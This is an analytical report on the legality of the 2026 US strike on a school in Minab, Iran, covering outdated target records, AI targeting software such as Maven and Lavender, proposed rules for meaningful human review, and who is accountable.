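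None of the three countries is a party to Additional Protocol I. All three are parties to the 1949 Geneva Conventions, but the law professor Gabor Rona explains in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) that these mainly protect people already in enemy hands and do not mention precautions in attack. The United States has also joined the Hague Convention of 1907, which requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare, as far as possible, buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. Schools are not listed, though Rona thinks they could reasonably be included.

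The main rules bind the three countries as customary law, meaning practices that states generally follow because they consider them legally required. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Bill Boothby (2026), a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, considers all three countries bound by the protocol's rules on attacking civilians and taking precautions. Both Rona and Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, say the United States accepts the duty to take precautions as customary law.

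The presumption of civilian status was more controversial in Washington. Earlier versions of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said that it was not part of customary international law and would probably increase the risk to civilians, because an enemy might exploit it by mixing its forces with civilians. According to Lawfare, an Army legal deskbook likewise said that the United States did not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law and used the same good-faith test for all targets.

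The Pentagon reversed this position in 2023. Under the revised text, quoted in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Military lawyers and scholars disagreed about the change. One post on the same site welcomed it as correcting a misstatement of international law, while another questioned whether the law required this presumption. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, still treated the 2023 text as current in April 2026, and no later revision appears to be public.

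The American presumption is broader than the one in Article 52 because it covers every kind of object. But information that a target is military, including a database label, can overcome it. The new wording would probably have made little difference in Minab unless officers also had to ask how old the label was.

### Judging a commander without hindsight

Boothby writes that investigators should judge a decision on the information available to the planners and commanders when they made it. He adds that attackers are responsible for obtaining as much relevant information as possible beforehand. Commanders therefore cannot excuse an error by saying they lacked information they failed to look for.

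Suppose the navy leaves the storehouse on Monday and an American missile hits it on Tuesday. A commander who checked it on Sunday and believed the navy was still there has probably made a reasonable mistake. If the navy left ten years ago and the commander relied on the old record, that belief is much harder to defend, even if it is just as sincere.

The US manual requires commanders to exercise due regard or diligence, not to make every possible check. According to Kumar, it does not count "mere poor military judgment" as a breach of the duty to take precautions, even when the mistake kills civilians. That exception might be reasonable for a commander who weighed two conflicting reports and chose the wrong one, but it is less clear that it should cover one who did not ask for a second report.

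The officer who approves a strike may see only a finished target folder, while someone else in the same military holds a note that contradicts it. The ICRC commentary accepts that people who order long-range attacks cannot be expected to know each target personally. But commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, according to a report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign cited by Völkerrechtsblog. The report was prepared for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

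Different people therefore have different duties. An officer on a night shift can reject a doubtful folder but cannot link two databases or hire more analysts. Kumar cites commentators who argue that the duty to obtain information can extend up the chain of command, potentially to the highest levels, because senior commanders can take measures that junior ones cannot. The United States is also responsible as a state for both the DIA and Central Command, so it could be in breach even if every officer who handled the school's folder behaved reasonably.

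### Was the Minab strike an honest mistake?

Nobody has produced evidence that American officers knew the building was a school. But lawyers disagree on whether an honest mistake can break the rule of distinction, and on whether officers did enough to avoid this one:

| Analysis | Did the strike break the rule of distinction? | Did US forces fail to take feasible precautions? |
|---|---|---|
| Rona | Doubtful, if officers honestly thought the school was part of the base | Almost certainly |
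| Boothby | It appears so | A question for the inquiry |
| *When Intelligence Fails* | Yes, on its face | Yes |
| Just Security's *In Response to the Letter by International Law Experts* | Not if the mistake was reasonable | Too early to say |

*When Intelligence Fails* treats distinction as an objective rule, under which the target must actually be military. The United States applies a softer version that requires only a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military. Rona's reading also depends on what the attackers believed. The objective reading spares the victims' country from having to prove what foreign officers were thinking, but a commander who took every possible precaution could still put the state in breach.

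This disagreement matters less if US forces also broke the duty to verify, and several facts suggest that they did. The school stood on a fixed site that American satellites could photograph, had been converted about ten years earlier, and had a website. Völkerrechtsblog cites law professor Marko Milanovic's argument that journalists identified the school from open sources, so the military could presumably have done so.

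The journalists had an easier job because they already knew which building to look at, while the planners had to check more than 1,000 targets for the first day. But at half an hour per target, twenty analysts could have checked 1,000 in about three working days, and the United States had weeks to prepare. Boothby writes that the long build-up provided "every incentive and opportunity" to choose the first day's targets with the greatest care.

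The strongest case that the strike was a lawful mistake comes from several former senior law-of-war advisers to the US Army, including Geoffrey Corn, according to CERL's *International law experts discuss possible violations of international law*. They were answering Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), a letter whose signers thought the strike likely violated the law. The former advisers objected that the signers did not explain why the planners or the commander should have distrusted the intelligence they received. An official assessment identified the building as military, and nobody can guarantee that every assessment in a large war is accurate. If it was reasonable to rely on that assessment, they argued, the strike was a tragic mistake and not a violation.

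They are right that a terrible result does not prove that anyone acted unreasonably. An air force could not function if each commander had to redo the work of the intelligence agencies. But the ICRC commentary they quote only partly supports them. It accepts that commanders must rely on what others tell them, but says that this does not reduce commanders' responsibility and that even slight doubt obliges them to ask for more information. The commentary is influential, though it does not bind states.

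The central question is therefore whether the officers had such doubts or should have had them. The former advisers noted that the letter mentioned no sign that anyone had been warned of a possible problem. They accepted that a case for recklessness might be viable if an investigation showed that someone had ignored such warnings. The letter appeared in April. In July, CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence on targets in Iran. If that report is accurate, it supplies much of the evidence the former advisers found missing.

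A warning that a record is old is a reason to check it, though not proof that it is wrong. If an officer sees that warning before a planned war and decides not to check a fixed target, the decision is very hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible".

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former DIA target analyst's account of the target database. The analyst said in a Sky documentary that analysts routinely warned their superiors that some records had gone years without review. Internal rules required officers to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The analyst also alleged that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey write that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless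 and not a genuine accident.

This argument may go too far for an individual officer, who could know that the database was generally unreliable without suspecting this entry. It is more persuasive for the institution, because if senior officials knew that many records were overdue for review, they had less reason to treat a label alone as verification.

On the reported facts, the failure to verify was probably unlawful, though the unpublished inquiry could change that assessment. It might show, for example, that analysts examined a recent image of the building shortly before the war and misread it despite a serious effort. It might also show that no one who approved the target saw the warnings, which would help those officers more than it would help the Pentagon. A breach of the duty to take precautions is not automatically a war crime, so who might face punishment is a separate question.

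### Precautions that did not depend on the label

Some precautions could have saved the children even if nobody had corrected the record. Amnesty International suggested that if US forces knew there was a school beside the base, they could have struck at night, when the school would have been empty. A night attack, like the one in Belgrade, would also have helped if they did not know about the school. The Americans may have had good reasons to begin the Iran war in the morning, but they would have to explain why they could not wait until dark to strike a fixed building in Minab.

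The duty of constant care continues after the first missile hits. *When Intelligence Fails* reports that the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and that the second missile struck that room. If an officer could see what was happening and could still stop the next missile, the law required the officer to do so once it became apparent that the building was a school. If the missiles flew close together on preset courses, the officer may have been unable to stop the next one. The legal question would then be whether planners should have scheduled several missiles without a chance to reassess between them.

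Iran had duties too. Article 58 of the protocol requires a defender to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control, and Boothby considers it a clear breach to locate the school so close to the compound. Human Rights Watch (2026) also thought that if Iran was using the compound for military purposes, it would have broken the law by putting civilians at unnecessary risk. But a breach by Iran would not remove the attacker's duty to verify. An attack on the base might be lawful even if it harmed the school next door, as long as the expected harm was not excessive, but the base's location could not make the school itself a lawful target.

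### Does a known error rate create doubt about each target?

If any chance of error counted as doubt, no attack would be lawful, because no intelligence is certain. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives no percentage for how much doubt is needed before a person must be presumed a civilian. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that it would apply this presumption only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment of the available information.

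A known error rate matters most when nobody has checked the individual target. Suppose 2% of the records in a target database are wrong. If a photograph from this morning shows missile launchers outside a listed building, the 2% hardly matters, because the officer has better evidence about that building. An officer who has only the database label has no reason to think the chance of an error is below 2%.

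The reported use of Lavender is close to this second situation. If officers relied on the software's score and checked only that the target was a man, the reported 10% error rate was the best available estimate of the chance that each man was wrongly marked. That estimate may have been too low, because the reported standard for counting a man as correctly marked, "affiliation with Hamas", is broader than the legal category of people the military may attack.

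The error rate can be much higher for names near the threshold. In the invented example where officers loosened the threshold to fill a quota, nine out of ten of the added people were civilians. An officer who knew this could not reasonably claim to have no doubt about their status, so Article 50 would require treating each of them as a civilian until someone found better evidence.

An error rate also helps show which checks are worth making. If 2% of records are wrong and each check takes half an hour, staff would need about 25 hours on average to find one wrong target. If 10% of the people on a list are wrongly marked and each check takes an hour, they would find one in about ten hours. An armed force that can spare this time before a planned attack would struggle to argue that checking was not feasible.

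A serious objection to judging attacks by error rates is that human analysts make mistakes too, so banning software that is wrong less often than they are could kill more civilians. The report on NATO's bombing noted that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate just because they fail in a few. The editor who introduced Boothby's post made a similar argument about Iran, calling it a "remarkable testament" to American and Israeli care that about 1,400 Iranians had reportedly been killed in attacks on more than 15,000 targets.

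A low death toll doesn't show that the attackers verified their targets, since a wrong strike on an empty building kills nobody. A good average doesn't excuse skipping an easy check on a particular target. Woodcock and Dorsey object to comparing machines with people at all, because in practice people and machines produce the result together.

A military should not gain a legal advantage by avoiding measuring the error rate, because it has a duty to seek information before an attack. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify includes assessing the reliability of any software that shapes the intelligence. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, goes further in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She says such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks, and that failing to configure them properly would itself violate the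 duty to take precautions. These are interpretations of a general rule, since Article 57 does not mention software.

### Can an attacker's own hurry limit what is feasible?

Less verification is feasible when time is short, but the attacker often decides how much time there is. A drone crew that finds an enemy missile launcher about to fire has only minutes. The planners of the Iran war, by contrast, chose the date and the number of targets.

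Speed can still have a legitimate military purpose. A surprise attack may destroy missiles before the enemy can fire or disperse them, and many governments define "feasible" to include military as well as humanitarian considerations. The U.S. Department of Defense stated in its 2023 manual revision that the law does not prevent commanders from acting at the "speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have.

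But the reason for speed has to apply to the particular target. It may apply to a mobile launcher that could be gone tomorrow, but not to a storehouse that will still be there. If planners can verify only 800 of 1,000 targets before the first day, they can start with those 800 and any urgent ones among the rest, and leave the remaining fixed buildings for later. They would lose some of the shock of a larger opening attack, which Rona suggests was part of the reason for striking so many targets at once. Avoiding that loss hardly seems a good enough reason to skip a half-hour check of a building whose record was years old.

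Woodcock and Dorsey warn that faster targeting could gradually change what lawyers regard as reasonable. If every commander approves hundreds of targets a day, a one-minute review may begin to look like normal care and an hour-long review unusually cautious. To prevent this, investigators would have to ask whether the attacker had a good reason to allow only a minute, and whether the officer used that minute well.

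## Which rules would make human review meaningful?

The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, but it doesn't specify how long an officer must spend on each one or what evidence the officer must see. Lawmakers, diplomats and campaigners have proposed rules to fill this gap, most of which require some form of human judgment or control. Few of these rules would stop an error already in the target record, because an officer can often comply by reading the record and agreeing with it.

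### Three standards of human involvement

The weakest standard requires only that a person approve each strike. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets met it, and so did the officials who approved the bombing in Belgrade. But the standard is easy to enforce, since an inspector can see whether somebody signed.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets the American standard as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The standard has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). American officials have defended the wording as flexible. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles leaves less time for thought than a planned raid on a storehouse, so the same amount of human judgment can't suit both. But the flexibility also makes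 the standard hard to break, because a commander can nearly always argue that the judgment used was appropriate.

The British advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It is usually taken to mean that the person reviewing an attack needs enough time, information and authority to judge it, so a signature alone would not count. How much of each is enough remains unsettled. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six US Senate bills on military AI and finds that none of them fully defines the phrase or specifies how much time, information and authority the person needs.

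### Five conditions an inspector could test

A military could enforce meaningful human control more easily if it turned the phrase into conditions that someone can check. The failures in Belgrade, Gaza and Minab suggest five:

| Condition | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Whether the reviewers had enough working hours for the number of targets |
| Access to the underlying intelligence and its date | Whether reviewers opened the images and know when someone last checked the building's use |
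| An independent source | Whether at least one source does not go back to the target record |
| Authority to refuse | How often reviewers refuse a target, and what happens when they do |
| A record of reasons | Whether reviewers wrote down the evidence that persuaded them |

A time standard would work better as a limit on how many targets each officer reviews than as a minimum number of minutes per target, since an officer can leave a folder open for half an hour and do something else. At half an hour per target, twenty reviewers working 12 hours a day could review 480 targets a day. US forces struck about 340 a day in Iran, so this limit would not necessarily have slowed them much. Urgent targets would need a separate rule.

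Reviewers should see the date when someone last checked what a building is used for, not the date of the newest file in its folder.

Of the five conditions, only an independent source directly supplies evidence against a wrong record. Independence depends on where the information came from, not how many databases contain it. The databases that shared the Belgrade embassy's old address should have counted as one source, and the phone book as a second.

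The conditions depend on each other. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong. If independent sources reveal 16 of these errors and reviewers act on three quarters of those, they will catch 12. The same reviewers may catch none if they have no independent source, however much time they have, or if they have a source but no time to open it.

Reviewers must be able to refuse a strike because of doubts they can't fully explain, like those of the officer who called Naples before the Belgrade strike. They should also be able to hold a strike because nobody has established what the building is. Inspectors could then compare the refusal rate with the error rate found in audits. If 2% of audited records are wrong, reviewers who approve 2,000 targets without refusing any have probably approved about 40 wrong ones.

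A record of reasons mainly helps investigators after a strike, but it can also prevent a strike. Hamre thought it would have done so in Belgrade. The reviewer should write the reasons, because a language model can produce a fluent justification from the label alone.

### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves out recommending software

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. It mainly addresses the danger that a weapon might attack something its operator never intended. Software that only recommends targets cannot attack anything by itself, since a person still has to order the strike.

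In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this reasoning flawed. The software influences which targets the officer sees, in what order and with what supporting evidence, so it narrows the decision before the officer makes it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise argues that the most urgent issue is AI's spread into more kinds of operations rather than autonomy itself.

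The gap is narrower than it may seem because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking those already selected. Maven does similar work, but on a screen at headquarters, not as part of a weapon. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors updating such definitions over replacing them.

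Extending the directive to Maven without changing the directive's standard would achieve little. An officer who approved the school in Minab as a target based on its database label could still claim to have used an appropriate level of judgment. The directive would also have to require a check of the label.

In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The order was part of a memorandum that Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* describes as also speeding up the adoption of AI. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Some Democrats feared that the revision would weaken safeguards, and Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what it would contain. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline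 or finished the text without releasing it.

A defense official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a person has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That claim goes further than the directive, which allows some weapons to select and engage targets on their own after review. By every published account, a person was in the loop in Minab.

### What Congress has proposed

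New American rules would come mainly through the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. Section 1524 of the House version would make the Pentagon extend the directive to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the section covers operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the extension would be a "big change".

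Section 1524 clearly covers Maven, but it leaves most of the new policy's content to the Pentagon. The policy would have to deal with human responsibility, audits, testing, training and ways to reduce risk. To reduce risk, the Pentagon could require a fresh source for each target, or it could require another signature.

The Senate committee's version has more detailed safeguards. It largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, introduced by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That act would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy where practicable. Section 1647, which covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, would require testing in realistic conditions, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. The Senate version would also have staff practice questioning and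 overriding the software.

Section 1647 centers on "ultimate human responsibility", which includes the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate "the use of force by the system". That requirement makes sense for a drone that can fire. Maven doesn't use force, and an officer can always decline its recommendation, so almost any review would meet that part of the definition. Another part requires the officer to understand the weapon's operational context, which is different from knowing whether the target is still a naval base.

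U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require systems to give operators timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of their data. This requirement comes closer than most proposals to addressing old records. But the bill applies only to weapon systems, and it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from its advance reviews. It would also make the highest-ranking officer with command over a system responsible for judging its use of force, and that officer could not read a thousand folders a day.

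U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) covers any AI capability the Pentagon operates and would preserve records of targeting decisions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), as her office describes it, is narrower, and its main targeting provision concerns lethal autonomous weapons.

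A House bill contains the most direct requirement for a second source. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. Missile defense would be exempt.

This proposal identifies the right problem, but "non-AI" is a poor substitute for "independent". The DIA's label on the school in Minab was a non-AI source, so an officer could have complied with the rule by checking Maven's recommendation against that label and finding that they matched. The rule might not even have applied to the school, because people had put the building in the database and the software only recommended it. Software that compared new satellite images with old ones might have revealed the error, but it would not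 count as a non-AI source.

The rule would help more with a system like Lavender, since an analyst would need some evidence about a man besides his score. It would still have to specify what the source must confirm. Checking that the voice on a phone is male would count as using a non-AI source, but would not show whether the man is a militant.

The proposals differ in whether they cover recommending software and in what they would do about a label that is already wrong:

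| Proposal | Does it reach software that only recommends? | Would it stop an error already in the record? |
|---|---|---|
| House section 1524 | Yes | Only if the Pentagon's new policy requires evidence from outside the record |
| Senate section 1647 | Yes, if used in targeting | Probably not, though its records could help prevent a repeat |
| Schiff bill | Only as part of a weapon system | Perhaps, if feedback about old data leads someone to check |
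| Kelly bill | Yes | Not directly |
| Gillibrand bill | Probably, for high-consequence uses | Only if something marks the output as uncertain |
| Slotkin bill | Mostly not | No |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs bill | Yes, for AI-generated targets | Only if the second source is independent of the record |

Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained people. A similar test would be useful for target recommendations, but it would need new evidence about each target. If testers scored people and software against the existing database, they would mark either one correct for repeating a wrong label.

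Another Senate bill, from Kelly and Tom Cotton, would make the Pentagon study how AI affects the people who use it. The study could produce the missing figures on how often military reviewers catch wrong recommendations, though it wouldn't correct any target record.

None of this is law yet, as far as the public record shows. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that the Senate bill stalled in July over the Iran war. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, wrote in September that the House had passed its own version 216–212 on July 22 and that negotiations between the chambers were about to start. On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). No agreed text appears to be public as of early December,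 so it is too early to say what the act will require. Just Security says the final votes usually come in December or January.

### The Red Cross, the United Nations and Geneva

The ICRC treats decision-support systems as a concern in their own right. In its position paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, it accepts that these systems could give people better information and so help them comply with the law, but warns that overreliance on them could lead to worse decisions. It wants human control and judgment preserved in any decision with serious consequences for people's lives. This principle clearly covers Maven and Lavender, but it is general, and it would stop an existing error only if armed forces turned it into a requirement to check the underlying data.

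The ICRC's best-known proposal, made in 2021, covers only autonomous weapons. It would set binding rules for them, including bans on those that target people and those with unpredictable effects. Lavender reportedly rated people and left the strikes to officers, so the bans would not apply to it.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI, especially in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those areas include systems that recommend targets. But the resolution isn't binding and sets no standard for reviewing a target, so it would not prevent a strike based on an old record.

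A separate UN process in Geneva deals with autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

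The Geneva decision probably doesn't cover systems that only recommend targets. The draft text that experts discussed in 2025 described an autonomous weapon as one that can engage a target without human intervention. Negotiators could widen that definition, but that would make agreement harder. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would leave the storehouse on the target list if an officer approved the strike.

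### Old rules, new standards or a ban?

Defenders of the current system argue that the law requires verification and that commanders already answer for their decisions. The defense official told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. New rules could also fall behind the technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said a policy might be outdated six months after adoption. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who favors oversight by Congress, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved.

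Those who would rely on existing practice have a good case that the errors don't originate with AI. People mislabeled the embassy in Belgrade without it, and the American manual already had age limits on data, vetting and repeated validation that could have caught the error about the school. But vetting was optional, and commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings about old data in Minab. Existing practice would stop an error in the record only if commanders applied checks they are currently free to skip, often when they are most rushed.

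Binding standards would limit that freedom. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for each strike that involves AI-generated targets. They also want careful human review of every such target at every stage, logs that people can read, and legal reviews of the software. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, is less worried about its revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Even so, he told NOTUS that Congress could usefully write into law the human role in the decision to use force.

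A binding standard can still require reviews that add no evidence. If 1,000 targets each go through four stages and every review takes ten minutes, the reviews will take about 670 hours, but they will add no evidence if all four reviewers read the same label. Checking each target once against an outside source for half an hour would take 500 hours and be far more likely to find the school. A standard would therefore be most effective against existing errors if it required an independent source and blocked a planned strike until someone had resolved any conflict between sources. Congress would also have to enforce the standard, and the Pentagon has already missed deadlines in its civilian-harm program.

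The third position is that militaries should not use AI to select targets at all. Its supporters can argue that no review standard will last through a war in which software produces targets faster than people can check them, and that commanders will always find a reason to shorten the review. The argument is strongest for systems that score people. Resembling people already labeled as militants is weak evidence of what someone has done, and the person cannot contest the score.

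A ban on such scoring would prevent a few wrong labels from producing thousands of wrong names. It would not correct the labels, and it would not have prevented the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade. The school in Minab was already in a database, so planners could have chosen it by hand. Slower work might have led them to choose fewer targets, though, and perhaps to leave the school out.

A broader ban would also be difficult to define. Just Security gives the example of an analyst who uses AI to sort satellite images and then checks the results, which seems to carry little more risk than working without AI. If the ban covered that analyst, it might also remove software that could detect a new playground. If it covered only software that proposes targets, a military could evade it by describing its target list as search results. A ban on using personal scores to nominate people for attack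 would be easier to define, because inspectors could ask whether a person was on the list before the software rated them.

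## Who is accountable when the error was made years before the strike?

No one is likely to go to prison for the error in the Minab school's record. A criminal conviction depends on what a particular person knew and did, but different people kept the record, noticed the change and approved the strike. It is easier to show that the United States is responsible as a state, though the families may find no court that can make it pay.

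Suppose an analyst learns that the navy has left the storehouse and that the building is now civilian, but records this in a file that nobody else reads. Five years later, an officer who does not know this orders the strike. A court cannot convict either of them by combining the analyst's knowledge with the officer's act.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Attacking civilians is a war crime only if someone directs the attack against them "wilfully", as Marta Bo of the Asser Institute explains. In the Galić case (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness (knowing of a serious risk and accepting it) but not carelessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the statute, although Iran could accept the court's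 jurisdiction over crimes on its territory.

Bo adds that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks it would be hard to deny that the people who targeted the school either intended an unlawful attack or accepted the risk of one. Her claim about intent seems too strong, because a planner who believes a building belongs to the navy does not intend to hit a school, however poor the reasons for that belief. Recklessness is more plausible, but only for people who had some reason to doubt the record. Human Rights Watch wants investigators to establish whether those responsible "should have known" about the school. A finding that they should have known would show negligence, which can justify discipline but usually not a war crimes conviction.

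American military law has lesser offenses that do not require intent, including negligent dereliction of duty and negligent homicide. The prosecutor still has to identify someone who had a duty to check the building and failed to do so.

### From the first analyst to the commander

It would be unfair to punish the analyst who first labeled the building as military, because the entry was probably correct at the time.

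Someone at the agency that kept the record may have neglected a duty to review it. But most offenses under military law must be charged within five years, so the deadline for an omission in 2016 or 2019 would normally have passed before the strike. For manslaughter, the five years would start with the deaths, but the prosecutor would have to show that an omission years earlier caused them, despite all the later reviews. Also, many DIA analysts are civilians, whom a court-martial can rarely try, though their agency could reprimand or dismiss them.

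In July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited press reports that an analyst had noted in 2019 that a naval facility had apparently become a school. That analyst may have come closest to preventing the strike. If the note was that specific, someone in American intelligence had identified the school almost seven years before the strike. The note still would not prove what the commanders knew unless they had seen it.

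Whether the staff who revalidated the target are liable depends on what their procedure required. If it told them only to confirm that the folder was complete, and they did, they did not neglect their duty. But an officer who was required to examine new images and signed without opening any could be guilty of dereliction, and perhaps also of making a false official statement. This might be the easiest case to prove against an individual, because the prosecutor would need only the procedure, the signature and a record of which files the officer had opened.

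Commanders could face the most serious charge if, as Cohen reported, they bypassed warnings about old intelligence. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular commander saw the warning for this target or knew that the list contained many such warnings. Suppose 500 targets carried a warning and 4% of their records were wrong. Anyone who approved all 500 should have expected about 20 mistaken strikes. The defense would argue that each target had only a 4% chance of being wrong, and the prosecution would argue that some mistaken strikes were almost certain. The prosecution's argument seems fairer if the commander dismissed the warnings as a group, but a conviction on that basis would be new.

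Commanders can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. That doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, so it does not apply if the analysts and staff only made mistakes.

### The officials above them and the company outside

The officials who cut staff and demanded a thousand targets for the first day probably affected the risk more than any single analyst did. Criminal law hardly applies to them, because choosing a budget or a date for an attack is normally a policy decision, not an offense. Congress can question them, withhold money and demand documents. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the 25 senators asked for the complete report by July 20, along with a plan to prevent a repeat, but that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on November 26.

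These officials also influence the investigation. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Civilian Protection Center's few remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The Pentagon chose a general from outside Central Command for its inquiry. This gives the investigator some distance from the officers who ran the strikes, but not from the leaders in Washington who decided on staffing. The New Arab reports that a source told CNN officials "knew within days" that old information had caused the mistake. The inquiry's harder task is to establish who should have updated that information and why they did not.

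If Maven failed to do what Palantir's contract specified, the Pentagon could demand repairs, withhold payment or end the contract. But if Maven accurately displayed an old label from a government database, it may have met every specification. O'Connor quotes Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, who says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and therefore don't get them.

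Palantir may still share responsibility for how the software presented the record. Bo says platforms of this kind let planners choose which datasets to use. But the design would be partly at fault if the company set a poor default or hid the record's date behind several clicks. Palantir engineers worked alongside soldiers during the army exercises with Maven, so it may be difficult to tell whether an engineer or a soldier chose a setting.

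The victims' families would be much less likely than the Pentagon to hold the company liable. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives sued the American government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected their claims, holding that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs authorized force. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court had already protected military suppliers from many claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about.

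### What the United States would owe

A claim against the state avoids many of these difficulties, because the United States is responsible for the conduct of both the DIA and Central Command. If it did not take the feasible precautions, it owes reparation even if no individual committed a crime.

Iran has cited UN experts in demanding compensation for the families, according to News Central's *Iran Demands Reparations Over Minab School Attack*. It has few ways to compel payment. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both countries have accepted its jurisdiction in some form, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s.

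American courts are also reluctant to examine why the military chose a target. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the government had linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied this and sued. In 2010 an appeals court in Washington dismissed their case, *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States*, without deciding whether the government had mislabeled the factory. The court considered the justification for the strike a political question.

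Governments can still agree to pay compensation. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case over Flight 655 at the International Court of Justice, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. Iran had relied on aviation treaties and a friendship treaty with the United States. The aviation treaties would not cover a strike on a school, and the United States announced in 2018 that it was ending the friendship treaty.

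### Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

After three earlier mistakes, the American government disciplined some of the people involved or nobody at all, and it paid very different amounts:

| Strike | Main error | Punishment | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | A CIA officer placed an address at the wrong building, weeks before the strike | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six | $4.5 million for the dead and injured, $28 million for the embassy |
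| Kunduz, 2015 | A gunship crew mistook a hospital for another building that night | The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody | $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury, plus $5.7 million to rebuild |
| Kabul, 2021 | A drone team misread a man's movements during one day | None | The Pentagon offered the families an undisclosed sum |

The CIA came closest to punishing an error made earlier in the targeting process. Symonds (2000) reports in *CIA disciplines seven officers over NATO's bombing of Chinese embassy* that the agency dismissed the officer who had worked out the target's location and reprimanded six others, including a senior manager. Symonds writes for the World Socialist Web Site, whose position is that the bombing was deliberate, but takes these details from a CIA statement. The agency also praised the analyst who had tried to stop the strike.

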